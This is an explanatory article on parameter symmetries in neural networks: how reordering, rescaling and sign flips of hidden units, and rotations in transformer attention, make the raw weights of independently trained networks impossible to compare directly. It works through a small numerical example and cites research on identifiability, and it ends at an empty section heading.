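# Why the connection weights of independently trained neural networks cannot be compared directly

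## What it means to compare two networks by their weights

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into another, such as a score for each object the photograph might show. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the rules for this conversion by adjusting a large set of internal numbers, called connection weights, until the outputs come out right on a collection of examples. Two people who train the same design of network on the same examples can get networks that perform equally well but whose weights look unrelated when compared side by side, so it is hard to tell from the weights whether the two networks learned the same thing.

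### How a small network computes

A neural network is made of units, each of which holds one number, its activation. Units are linked by connections, and each connection has a weight. A unit sends another unit its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a unit with activation 1 and a connection of weight 0.02 contributes 0.02 to the unit it feeds. The receiving unit adds up these contributions and then adds its bias, a constant that does not depend on the network's input. A negative weight lowers this total instead of raising it.

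Most units then put this sum through an activation function. A common one is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero, so ReLU(6) is 6 and ReLU(−6) is 0. Without this bend at zero, a network of any depth would amount to a single weighted sum of its inputs.

Units are usually arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data and the output layer holds the answer, and the designer decides what each unit in those two layers stands for. The hidden units lie between them, and training determines their roles. A unit's fan-in is the list of weights leading into it.

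Here is a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, a and b, two hidden units that use ReLU, and one output unit that simply adds up what it receives. All biases are zero. The fan-in of the first hidden unit is (2, 0), so it doubles a and takes nothing from b. The fan-in of the second is (0, 1), so it takes b as it is. The weights from the two hidden units to the output are 1 and −3. Put together, the network computes

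output = ReLU(2a) − 3 ReLU(b).

For a = 3 and b = 1, the hidden activations are 6 and 1, and the output is 6 − 3 = 3. For a = −3 and b = 1, the first hidden unit receives −6, ReLU turns this into 0, and the output is 0 − 3 = −3. Large networks do the same kind of arithmetic with far more numbers. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights and biases.

Training uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Suppose the correct output for a = 3 and b = 1 is 5, but the network outputs 3. If the loss is the squared error, it is 4. Gradient descent calculates how fast the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For the outgoing weight of 1, the rate is 2 × (3 − 5) × 6 = −24, so raising the weight lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.01, the weight goes from 1 to 1.24, and that change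 alone would bring the output from 3 to 4.44. The same step also adjusts every other weight and bias, each according to its own rate. Real training starts from random weights and repeats the step many times over many examples.

### Why anyone would look at the weights

Training a network of fixed design changes only its weights and biases, which researchers often call "weights" collectively. Activations change with each input, but the weights stay the same. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, a philosophy thesis that tests theories of representation on families of small networks, accordingly locates a network's long-term knowledge in its configuration of weights. The weights therefore seem the natural place to check whether two networks learned the same thing.

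Xiao, Liu and Bamler (2024) point out in *A Compact Representation for Bayesian Neural Networks By Removing Permutation Symmetry* that people choosing between two trained networks usually compare their scores on held-out data, meaning examples kept back from training, and rarely compare their weights. The scores show which network does better on those examples, but they are much weaker evidence that the two work the same way. A network can learn a pattern that exists only because of how someone collected the data, a danger Townsend also describes, and a test set collected the same way will not expose it. A sound comparison of weights would not depend on the choice of test examples.

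There are also practical reasons to compare weights. Public repositories now hold very large numbers of trained networks, and *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that treat those networks' weights as data, for example to search for a suitable model or to predict how well one will perform. In *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) studies ways to combine independently trained networks into one by operating on their weights, without further training data. The simplest way is to average two networks weight by weight, which makes sense only if the weights in each pair have the same function.

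### Three measures of likeness

Comparing two networks directly means pairing each weight in one with the weight at the same position in the other and measuring how alike the pairs are. Two weights are at the same position if their connections run between the same two places, such as from input 1 to hidden unit 2. To make the comparison, one writes out each network's weights as a list in the same fixed order. For the small network above, with the two fan-ins first and the outgoing weights last, the list is (2, 0, 0, 1, 1, −3). These six numbers are also the coordinates of a point in a six-dimensional space, called weight space, which has one axis for each weight.

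Call the two lists u and v. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between the two points:

$$d(u,v)=\sqrt{\sum_i (u_i-v_i)^2}$$

If the distance between two networks' weights showed whether they had learned the same thing, a small distance would mean that they had reached nearly the same solution, and a large distance would mean that they had reached different ones. The distance has no fixed maximum, so a distance of 4 may be large for one pair of networks and trivial for another.

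Cosine similarity measures the angle between the two lists, seen as arrows from the origin:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

The cosine similarity between two networks' weight vectors runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite directions), and it does not depend on the overall size of the weights. If this comparison worked, it would show whether two networks had the same pattern of strong and weak, positive and negative connections, even when one network's weights were larger throughout.

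Correlation is the cosine between the two lists after subtracting each list's average. It would show whether the weights that are high in one network are also high in the other, regardless of each list's average.

The table compares the small network with an exact copy and three altered versions. It also shows each network's output for a = 3 and b = 1, for which the original outputs 3.

| Second network | Its weights | Euclidean distance | Correlation | Cosine similarity | Output |
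|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | (2, 0, 0, 1, 1, −3) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Every weight doubled | (4, 0, 0, 2, 2, −6) | 3.87 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| 1 added to every weight | (3, 1, 1, 2, 2, −2) | 2.45 | 1 | 0.86 | 10 |
| Every sign reversed | (−2, 0, 0, −1, −1, 3) | 7.75 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Networks whose weights correlate perfectly can still produce different outputs, in this case 3, 12 and 10. Only a Euclidean distance of exactly zero guarantees that two networks of the same design compute the same thing. Independently trained networks (networks trained from separately drawn random starting weights, with no shared checkpoint) essentially never reach it. Even without the difficulties described below, high scores on the other two measures do not guarantee that two networks compute the same thing.

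*Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf, 2025) compares whole networks by cosine similarity and by Manhattan distance, which is related to Euclidean distance but adds up the absolute differences. *Asynchronous Hebbian/anti-Hebbian networks* (2025) compares individual units, using the cosine between the fan-ins of units with the same number. This is possible there because all the models have the same weight structure.

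In *How do Connectionist Networks Compute?* (2005), the philosophers O'Brien and Opie ran a simple test that compared the weights of independently trained colour-sorting networks. Each input was a reflectance spectrum, 61 numbers giving the amount of light a coloured card reflects at wavelengths from 400 to 700 nanometres, and the output was one of five colour names. The design, taken from earlier work by Laakso and Cottrell, has three hidden units, which gives 61 × 3 = 183 weights between the input and hidden layers. O'Brien and Opie trained 20 networks to nearly 100% accuracy from different starting weights and correlated the hidden-layer weights of every pair, 190 pairs in all. The correlations formed a bell curve around an average of zero.

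A result of zero could mean that the 20 networks found 20 unrelated ways to tell red from green, since we would expect zero from unrelated lists of numbers. It could also come from a fault in the measurement, and there are good reasons to suspect one.

### What stands in the way

Townsend calls comparing corresponding weights the "simplest and most direct" way to compare two networks, but he sets it aside. He wants to answer the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, who doubted that differently configured networks could share any content, and he finds that he cannot do so by comparing weights.

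His most basic objection is that weights can be paired only between networks with the same number of units in the same arrangement. If the small network gains a third hidden unit, it has nine weights instead of six, because two more lead into the new unit and one leads out. Those three have no counterparts in the original network, so none of the formulas above applies, since each needs two lists of equal length.

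Even networks of the same size cannot be compared directly by their weights, because training involves chance. The starting weights are random, and so, usually, is the order of the training examples. A number called the seed fixes these choices for a given run, so changing the seed changes the path that training takes through weight space and, usually, the final weights. Townsend concludes that final weights can vary considerably between networks with similar or even identical performance. Hepburn and colleagues note that a different data order can alter the course of training even when the starting weights and all the settings are identical.

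Townsend's remaining objection is that no generally accepted method exists for comparing what different patterns of weights represent. This would apply even if every weight had a proper counterpart in the other network. Suppose two networks of the same size have a cosine similarity of 0.3. There is no way to tell whether that is a lot, because nobody has a scale that converts a difference in weights into a difference in what the networks learned. The small network shows why a simple scale is unlikely. If b is never positive in the data, the second hidden unit always has activation 0, so changing its outgoing weight from −3 to −300 would not affect any output on that data, even though the Euclidean distance between the two versions would be 297. On other data, where b is often positive, changing the weight from −3 to −2 would alter many outputs, at a distance of only 1.

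Another obstacle, which may be the most damaging, is that we can call two weights "corresponding" only if we already know which hidden unit in one network goes with which hidden unit in the other. The designer has settled this for inputs and outputs, so the first input is a in both networks. Nothing settles it for hidden units, because "hidden unit 1" is only the unit that comes first in the computer's memory. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) report that researchers usually treat the numbering as arbitrary. The survey concentrates on activations and outputs, and mentions methods that compare weights only briefly, in an appendix.

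A second training run could produce the same two hidden units as the small network but in the opposite order, so that the unit that responds to b comes first. The two networks would give the same output for every input, but direct comparison would pair the weight of 2 with a 0, and the outgoing 1 with the −3. Xiao and colleagues conclude that, because hidden units can be reordered in this way, Euclidean distances between sets of weights are not meaningful as they stand.

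The order of the hidden units probably does not explain the colour networks' correlations on its own. Three hidden units can be arranged in only six orders. If all 20 networks had shared the same three fan-ins in random order, about one pair in six, or some 32 of the 190, would have matched by chance and given a correlation near 1. A bell curve around zero does not contain such a cluster, so the fan-ins themselves must have differed between networks in size, shape or both.

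## Different weights that compute the same function

Reordering the hidden units is one of several ways to change a network's weights without changing what it computes. Researchers call such a change a parameter symmetry. It must leave the output the same for every possible input, not just for the inputs in one data set. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the known symmetries. Most of them follow one algebraic pattern, which is easiest to see in reordering.

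### Swapping hidden units

A network with one hidden layer and no biases computes

$$y = W_2\, f(W_1 x).$$

Here x is the list of inputs. W₁ is a matrix, or table, of weights in which each row is the fan-in of one hidden unit, so W₁x is the list of sums that the hidden units receive. The activation function f acts on each sum separately. W₂ holds the outgoing weights, with one column for each hidden unit. For the small network of the previous section,

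$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&-3\end{pmatrix}.$$

To reorder the hidden units, take a permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in each row and each column and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying W₁ by P from the left shuffles its rows, so the hidden units receive the same sums in a new order. Because f treats all units alike, shuffling before f gives the same result as shuffling after it: f(Pz) = P f(z). Multiplying W₂ from the right by P⁻¹, the matrix that undoes P, shuffles the outgoing weights to match. Put together,

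$$(W_2P^{-1})\,f(PW_1x)=W_2P^{-1}P\,f(W_1x)=W_2\,f(W_1x).$$

If the network has biases, each hidden unit's bias moves with the unit, and the output biases stay where they are. Any two units in a hidden layer can be swapped as long as they share an activation function. If half the units in a layer used ReLU and the other half used a different function, one could reorder the units within each half but not swap units between the halves.

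The small network has only one possible swap, which turns the weight list (2, 0, 0, 1, 1, −3) into (0, 1, 2, 0, −3, 1). The two terms of the sum change places, so for a = 3 and b = 1 the output is still −3 × 1 + 1 × 6 = 3. But the cosine similarity between the two lists is −6/15 = −0.4, which could be mistaken for evidence that the two networks had learned partly opposite things.

Zhao and colleagues credit this symmetry to a 1990 paper by the engineer Robert Hecht-Nielsen. It extends to networks with many hidden layers, as Chijiwa (2023), in *Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks*, writes out. Every hidden layer i gets its own permutation Pᵢ, chosen independently of the others, and the weights leading into that layer change from Wᵢ to

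$$P_i\,W_i\,P_{i-1}^{-1}.$$

The rows of each weight matrix follow the new order of the layer the weights lead into, and the columns follow the new order of the layer they come from. The input and output layers keep their order.

### Rescaling and sign flips

Reordering works because f(Pz) = P f(z). Applying P before the activation function gives the same result as applying it after, so the next set of weights can undo it. Other changes also have this property, and which ones do depends on f.

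For ReLU and any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z). Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c therefore leaves the network's output unchanged. With c = 10, the incoming weights of the small network's first hidden unit change from (2, 0) to (20, 0), and its outgoing weight changes from 1 to 0.1. For a = 3, the unit's activation is now 60 instead of 6, but it still contributes 60 × 0.1 = 6 to the output. A negative c would not work. With c = −1, the input to ReLU would be −6, so the activation would be 0.

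| Second network | Its weights | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Output for a = 3, b = 1 | Same function as the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units swapped | (0, 1, 2, 0, −3, 1) | 6.48 | −0.40 | 3 | Yes |
| First unit rescaled by 10 | (20, 0, 0, 1, 0.1, −3) | 18.02 | 0.64 | 3 | Yes |
| Swapped and rescaled | (0, 1, 20, 0, −3, 0.1) | 20.78 | −0.04 | 3 | Yes |
| Every weight doubled | (4, 0, 0, 2, 2, −6) | 3.87 | 1 | 12 | No |

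The only network that computes a different function from the original has the smallest distance from it and a cosine similarity of 1 with it, so both measures rank these networks in the wrong order.

The units can be ordered in only finitely many ways, but c can be any positive number, so the rescaled versions of a network form a continuous curve that extends infinitely far in weight space. When c is a million, the small network's weights are at a distance of about two million from their original values, yet it still computes the same function. Rescaling affects cosine similarity somewhat less. It never changes the sign of a weight, so the cosine between a network and its rescaled version cannot fall below zero. Only swapping units or changing signs can make it negative.

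Tanh is an S-shaped activation function that maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of a tanh unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together does not change the function the network computes. For example, a unit with no bias, an incoming weight of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 4 turns an input of 2 into 4 × tanh(1) ≈ 3.05. With weights of −0.5 and −4, it gives −4 × tanh(−1), which is also about 3.05. Rescaling does not work for tanh, because doubling the input does not double the output: tanh(2) is about 0.96, while twice tanh(1) is about 1.52.

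Reversing the sign of every weight in the small network changed its output from 3 to 0 when its units used ReLU. If the units use tanh instead, the same reversal does not change the output, which is −1.28 for a = 3 and b = 1 in both versions. The two sets of weights have a cosine similarity of −1 but compute the same function.

The logistic function, another S-shaped curve, runs from 0 to 1 and allows sign flips with one extra adjustment. Flipping the sign of its input changes a unit's activation from s to 1 − s. To compensate, one has to flip the sign of each outgoing weight and add the weight's original value to the bias of the unit it leads to.

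Zhao and colleagues also list symmetries that come from parts of a network other than its activation functions. Batch normalisation, a step in many image networks, takes the sums a unit receives over a batch of examples, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. If a unit receives 1 and 3, it passes on −1 and 1. If its incoming weights were ten times larger, it would receive 10 and 30 and still pass on −1 and 1, so the incoming weights can be rescaled without changing the outgoing ones. Even the weights into the output layer, where every unit has a fixed meaning, can change without affecting the network's predictions. Classifiers usually convert their output scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and so do scores of 5 and 4. Adding the same list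 of numbers to the incoming weights of every output unit shifts all the scores equally, so the probabilities stay the same.

### Counting the versions

A layer of n hidden units has n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 possible orders. The small network has 2, a layer of ten units has 3,628,800, and a layer of 512 units, a modest size, has about 10¹¹⁶⁶. Each hidden layer can be reordered independently, so the counts multiply, and a network with two 512-unit layers has more than 10²³³³ versions.

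Each unit in a layer of n tanh units can also have either sign, so the layer has 2ⁿ × n! equivalent versions. That is about 3.7 billion for ten units and about 5 × 10¹³²⁰ for 512 units. A ReLU layer has infinitely many equivalent versions, because its units can be rescaled.

Weights can look unrelated because a layer's units can be ordered in so many ways. If two copies of the same layer have their units in random order, on average one unit will be at the same position in both, however many units the layer has. With 512 units, a direct comparison would typically pair one unit's incoming weights with their counterpart and the other 511 units' weights with those of different units. Unless the units are much alike, the correlation between the two copies' weights will be close to zero.

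The six possible orders of the hidden units could not explain the correlations between the colour-sorting networks, but the signs may also matter. If the units had an S-shaped activation function, each network would have 2³ × 6 = 48 equivalent versions. Suppose that all 20 networks had found the same three fan-ins, equal in length, averaging zero and uncorrelated with one another, and that they differed only in the order and signs of their units. Each fan-in would then add 1/3 to a pair's correlation if it had the same position and sign in both networks, subtract 1/3 if only the sign differed, and contribute nothing if the position differed. About 182 of the 190 pairs should have a correlation of −1/3, 0 or 1/3, in nearly equal shares, and only about 8 should reach 1 or −1. Small differences between runs would blur the three groups into one hump around zero, much like the bell curve that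 O'Brien and Opie reported. The colour networks may still have been different, but an average correlation of zero is weak evidence that they were.

### Symmetries of transformers

GPT-3 and most other large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. Attention layers, which move information between tokens, alternate with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Each layer takes these vectors as input and adds its output to them. The running total for a token is called the residual stream.

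A feed-forward layer has the same form as the network above, with biases, so its hidden units can be put in any order without changing the function it computes. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, point out that the activation function determines whether any changes besides reordering preserve the function. ReLU also allows rescaling. GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU that many transformers use, does not, because doubling its input does not double its output. GELU(2) is about 1.95, while twice GELU(1) is about 1.68.

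Attention layers have far more freedom. Each consists of several heads that work side by side, and the layer adds up their results, so the order of the heads does not matter. Inside a head there are four weight matrices, called query, key, value and output. The query and key matrices determine how strongly one token draws on another. For tokens with vectors xₘ and xₙ, written as rows, the score is

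$$(x_m W^Q)(x_n W^K)^{\top} = x_m\, W^Q (W^K)^{\top} x_n^{\top},$$

where ⊤ means swapping rows and columns. No activation function separates the two matrices, so the score depends only on their product. One can multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix (one that another matrix can undo), provided that one makes the compensating change to the key matrix. Suppose that a token's query is (1, 2) and another token's key is (3, 1), so that the score is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. Now change the weights so that every query has its second number added to its first, and every key has its first number subtracted from its second. The query becomes (3, 2), the key becomes (3, −2), and the score is 9 − 4 = 5 again.

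The value and output matrices determine what a token receives from the tokens it attends to. They also occur only as a product, so the same freedom applies to them. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025) works out the case where the change is a rotation and shows that the query, key and value biases must be rotated with the weights.

Such changes amount to choosing different coordinates for the head's internal vectors. If each vector has 64 numbers, an invertible matrix has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries that can vary, and each head allows two such matrices. One could therefore vary the attention weights of a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads in nearly 1.2 million independent directions without changing its output.

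How the transformer keeps track of word order can restrict this freedom. Attention by itself ignores the order of the tokens, so designers add a positional encoding. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, compare two common kinds. Sinusoidal encoding adds a fixed vector for each position to the token's vector before attention begins. The attention formula itself stays the same, and so do its symmetries. Rotary encoding, which many recent language models use, turns queries and keys through angles that depend on their positions. This puts a rotation between the query and key matrices:

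$$x_m\, W^Q R_{m-n} (W^K)^{\top} x_n^{\top}.$$

The two compensating changes now cancel only if each gives the same result whether it is applied before or after the rotation. Suppose the two tokens in the example above are far enough apart that the rotation is a quarter turn. The original key (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3), and its score with the query (1, 2) is 5. The altered key (3, −2) becomes (2, 3), and its score with the altered query (3, 2) is 12. The changes don't affect the score for two tokens at the same position, but they change it at other distances.

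Rotary encoding rotates the numbers in each query and key in pairs. A change to the query matrix can then be cancelled by a change to the key matrix only if it rotates each pair within its own plane or scales both numbers in the pair equally. For a head with 64 numbers per query, this reduces the degrees of freedom from 4,096 to 64. Rotary encoding doesn't restrict the corresponding changes to the value and output matrices, because it applies no rotation between them.

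The last symmetry is a rotation of the entire residual stream. Layers communicate only by reading from the stream and adding to it, so one can rotate it without changing the function the model computes, as long as every matrix that reads from it or writes to it changes accordingly. The rotation must be the same at every layer. Gelberg, Eitan and colleagues (2025) note in *GradMetaNet* that reordering the residual stream has the same constraint, whereas each feed-forward layer can order its hidden units independently.

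Whether a network can compute the same function with a rotated residual stream depends on its normalisation layers. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. A rotation does not change that number, so rotating before or after RMSNorm gives the same result. For example, RMSNorm turns (3, 4) into (0.85, 1.13). A quarter turn takes (3, 4) to (−4, 3), which RMSNorm turns into (−1.13, 0.85), the quarter turn of (0.85, 1.13). LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the entries, so rotating before or after it can give different results. It turns both (3, 4) and (−4, 3) into (−1, 1), but a quarter turn of (−1, 1) is (−1, −1).

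Theus and colleagues describe a way round this, which they credit to Ashkboos and others (2024). One can rewrite LayerNorm as RMSNorm by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring weight matrices, and the rewritten model permits rotations. RMSNorm's learned scale factors, one for each entry, must also move into those matrices, because a rotation would otherwise mix entries with different factors.

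### Whether these are all the ways

If reordering, rescaling and sign flips were the only ways to get the same function from different weights, one could correct for them, and any remaining difference in weights would mean a difference in function. This is nearly true for tanh networks. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that if two tanh networks with one hidden layer compute the same function, and no network with fewer hidden units computes it, then one is a reordered and sign-flipped version of the other. The tanh version of the small network meets this condition, so it has exactly 2² × 2! = 8 versions with two hidden units.

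Fefferman and Markel (1993), in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output*, extended the result to any number of layers. They proved that the output determines the number of layers and units as well as the weights, up to order and sign. Their proof assumes that no weight or bias is zero, that no two biases in a layer have the same absolute value, and that certain ratios of weights do not equal simple fractions. Randomly drawn weights almost always meet these conditions. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, study the same question for a wider family of S-shaped activation functions.

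These theorems apply to networks whose outputs are identical for every input. Two training runs usually produce networks that agree on most inputs but not all, and the theorems do not imply that such networks have approximately the same weights.

ReLU networks are more complicated. Zhang and colleagues state that reordering accounts for all equivalent versions of ordinary layered networks, which is too strong, since rescaling already gives others. Rescaling and reordering together do not exhaust the possibilities either. Consider a ReLU network with three hidden units that computes

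$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a)+\mathrm{ReLU}(b)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-a-b).$$

The network computes ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) + ReLU(−a − b), so for a = 3 and b = 1 its output is 3 + 1 + 0 = 4. Reversing the signs of the fan-ins while keeping the outgoing weights the same gives ReLU(−a) + ReLU(−b) + ReLU(a + b), which is 0 + 0 + 4 = 4. The two networks agree for all inputs, because changing a ReLU unit's input from z to −z lowers its activation by z, and the three inputs a, b and −a − b add up to zero, so the changes cancel. This is a further symmetry, since no reordering or positive rescaling can turn a fan-in of (1, 0) into (−1, 0). It requires the fan-ins to cancel exactly, which would almost never happen with weights from ordinary training.

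Different weights can also compute the same function without a coincidence. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) uses the term "hidden symmetry" for any change beyond reordering and rescaling that preserves the function, and describes four ways one can arise. The simplest is a unit that is never active. A unit in the second hidden layer receives only the outputs of ReLU units, which are never negative. If all its incoming weights and its bias are negative, its activation is zero for every input, and small changes to those weights do not change the function.

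A weight can also take different values without changing the function if the two units it connects are never active on the same input. Suppose the first hidden layer computes h₁ = ReLU(a) and h₂ = ReLU(−a), and a unit in the second computes ReLU(w h₁ + h₂), where w is negative. When a is positive, h₂ is zero and the second-layer unit receives wa, which is negative, so it outputs zero. When a is negative, h₁ is zero and w has no effect. The second-layer unit therefore gives the same output whether w is −1 or −50, even though each of the units that w connects is active for many inputs.

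A third possibility is that a layer's activations always obey some linear relation. If the third activation is always the sum of the first two, adding 5 to each of a next-layer unit's weights from the first two and subtracting 5 from its weight from the third leaves its total input unchanged. Finally, a ReLU in a later layer can output zero for different inputs that earlier layers distinguished, so the weights that distinguished them lose some or all of their effect.

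The weights of a ReLU network can have this freedom even when every unit is needed, although Sussmann's theorem might suggest otherwise. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) construct networks in which removing any unit would change the function, but the weights can still vary continuously, beyond rescaling, without changing it. These networks fill a region of weight space with positive volume.

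Grillo and Montúfar also prove that, for every ReLU design whose input and hidden layers each have at least two units, some region of weight space contains only networks without hidden symmetries. Grigsby and colleagues had earlier proved this for designs in which no layer is narrower than the input. Each hidden unit has one rescaling that leaves the function unchanged, so the number of independent directions in which a design's function can vary is at most the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units. The result about regions without hidden symmetries implies that this maximum is reached somewhere in weight space. The small network has nine weights and biases and two hidden units, so its maximum is seven directions.

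Neither theorem shows how common hidden symmetries are in practice. Grigsby and colleagues estimated this for untrained networks with random weights. The chance that a network had no hidden symmetries fell towards zero as they added layers, and rose towards one as they increased the number of inputs and the width of the layers together. Training could change these proportions.

Tran and colleagues show that, for a single attention layer, the changes described above are the only ones that leave the function unchanged, with or without rotary encoding. This holds when the weight matrices have full rank (no redundant columns) and no two heads compute the same scores, which is true of nearly all weights. The result does not extend to the whole transformer, and Tran and colleagues know of no complete list of symmetries across the layers of a deep model.

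### What a distance between weights can show

Two networks can compute the same function even when their weights are far apart. In ReLU networks, rescaling alone can make the distance between two sets of weights that compute the same function arbitrarily large. Cosine similarity is also unreliable, since it can be −1 for two tanh networks that give the same output on every input.

To avoid this error, a measure must give the same result whichever equivalent version of each network is used. For an ordinary ReLU network, the result must not depend on the order of the hidden units in each layer or on how a unit's overall strength is divided between its incoming and outgoing weights. For a tanh network, it must not depend on the order of the hidden units or on whether the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights are flipped together. For a transformer, it must not depend on the order of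 the heads and feed-forward units, the coordinates inside each head or, where the normalisation allows it, the rotation of the residual stream.

One approach is to convert each network to a standard version before comparing. For the small network, this means scaling each unit's fan-in to length 1, multiplying its outgoing weight by the fan-in's original length, and listing the unit with the larger outgoing weight first. The original network, the swapped version, the rescaled version and the one with both changes all become (1, 0, 0, 1, 2, −3). The distances of the three altered versions from the original therefore fall from 6.48, 18.02 and 20.78 to zero. The network with doubled weights, which computes a different function, becomes (1, 0, 0, 1, 8, −12), at a distance of 10.8, so it now correctly ranks as the farthest from the original.

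Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993) applied the idea of a standard version to tanh networks in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*. They derived equations for regions of weight space just large enough to contain a version of every such network. But sorting the units by a rule is an unreliable way to compare trained networks. If two units have outgoing weights of 2.00 and 2.01, a tiny change in either can reverse their order and sharply change the measured distance. Taking the smallest distance over all possible orders is more reliable, but it requires a unit-matching algorithm because 10¹¹⁶⁶ orders are too many to try.

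Another approach is to compare only quantities that the symmetries do not change. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, one such quantity is the product of a weight into a hidden unit and a weight out of it. In the rescaling above, this product is 2 both before (2 × 1) and after (20 × 0.1). In an attention head without rotary encoding, the query-key product and the value-output product are also unchanged, and Theus and colleagues treat them as the head's standard description. These products still depend on the coordinates of the residual stream, so comparing them between two models first requires a common set of coordinates.

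A measure can also ignore too many differences between weights. In the rotary example, the altered and original weights had the same query-key product but gave scores of 12 and 5 for tokens a quarter turn apart, so a measure based on that product alone would treat two different heads as identical. Measures can still ignore too few differences, because there is no complete list of symmetries for deep ReLU networks or whole transformers. Even a measure that allows for every known symmetry can find a distance between two networks that compute the same function.

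## How starting weights and training order decide the final weights

Training can produce many possible sets of weights, and the set a particular run reaches depends largely on chance. Two networks of the same design end up with different weights if either their starting weights or the order of their training data differs. They usually also give different answers on some inputs.

### Why the starting weights must be random

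Starting every network with all its weights set to the same value, such as 1, would remove one source of chance, but the hidden units within each layer would stay identical throughout training. Suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, two ReLU hidden units and one output, and every weight is 1. For a = 3 and b = 1, each hidden unit has activation 4, so the output is 8. If the correct output is 5 and the loss is the squared error, the gradient is 2 × (8 − 5) × 4 = 24 for each outgoing weight. For the incoming weights, it is 2 × (8 − 5) × 1 × 3 = 18 for those from a and 2 × (8 − 5) × 1 × 1 = 6 for those from b. After a gradient descent step of size 0.01, both units have incoming weights (0.82, 0.94) and outgoing weight 0.76, so they are still identical.

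The two units are still identical, so the next step will change them identically. However long training lasts, the network can compute only what a network with one hidden unit could compute. If every weight started at zero, training would not change any of them, because each rate contains a factor of zero.

A small difference in starting weights is enough to make the two units diverge. If the second outgoing weight starts at 0.9 instead of 1, the same step changes their incoming weights to (0.844, 0.948) and (0.860, 0.953), and the units then respond differently to the same inputs. Designers therefore draw the starting weights at random, usually from a bell curve centred on zero. A common rule for ReLU networks is to set the variance to 2/n for a unit with n incoming connections, so a typical starting weight for a unit with 512 connections is about 0.06 in magnitude.

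### Why a unit's position does not reveal its role

In a plain fully connected network, every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the layer before. All hidden units in a layer get their random starting weights by one shared rule, and training updates those weights by another shared rule. A hidden unit's position in the layer therefore doesn't affect which role it is likely to take on.

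Let θ stand for all the weights and biases, and Pθ for the same network with its hidden units in a different order. Since the draw has no preference among units, the starting weights θ₀ and Pθ₀ are equally probable. One step of gradient descent with step size η is

$$T(\theta)=\theta-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta),$$

where ∇L(θ) is the list of rates at which the loss changes with each weight. Reordering the units does not change the loss, so each unit has the same rates in its new position as it had in the old one. Reordering and then taking a step therefore gives the same result as taking a step and then reordering:

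$$T(P\theta)=P\,T(\theta).$$

The same holds after any number of steps. If a run from θ₀ ends at θ, a run from Pθ₀ on the same examples ends at Pθ. The two starts are equally probable, so the two ends are as well. Now write wᵢₖ for the final weight from input k to hidden unit i. For any two hidden units i and j in the first hidden layer,

$$\mathbb{E}[w_{ik}]=\mathbb{E}[w_{jk}],$$

where 𝔼 means the average over all possible runs. The weights from a given input share their whole probability distribution, not just their average. Between two hidden layers, where neither end of a connection has a fixed meaning, every weight has the same distribution.

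Suppose training always ends at either the small network from the first section, (2, 0, 0, 1, 1, −3), or its swapped version, (0, 1, 2, 0, −3, 1). Each must then occur half the time. The expected fan-in of each hidden unit is (1, 0.5), which neither unit has in any run. If hidden unit 1 responds to b in one run, it is no more likely than hidden unit 2 to respond to b in the next. Averaging each weight over many independent runs would produce a network whose hidden units are all nearly identical, which random starting weights are meant to prevent.

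The argument also covers common refinements of gradient descent, as long as they apply the same rule to every unit. In *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023) derive the equivalent result that all orders of the hidden units are equally probable after training, so the weights within a layer have identical distributions. They also plotted one outgoing weight against the other for 10,000 trained networks with two hidden units each. The largest cluster of points appeared twice, as mirror images, once for each order of the units.

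Flipping the signs of all the weights into and out of a layer of tanh units, along with the units' biases, leaves the network's function unchanged. If the starting weights are drawn symmetrically around zero, training is equally likely to produce either version. The correlation between two independent networks' incoming weights is then as likely to be 0.3 as −0.3, so it averages zero over many pairs, whatever the networks have learned. ReLU networks do not have this sign symmetry, so their weights can correlate slightly on average. But a correlation that comes from averages shared by every unit in the layer does not show which unit in one network corresponds to which in the other.

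### What different starting weights lead to

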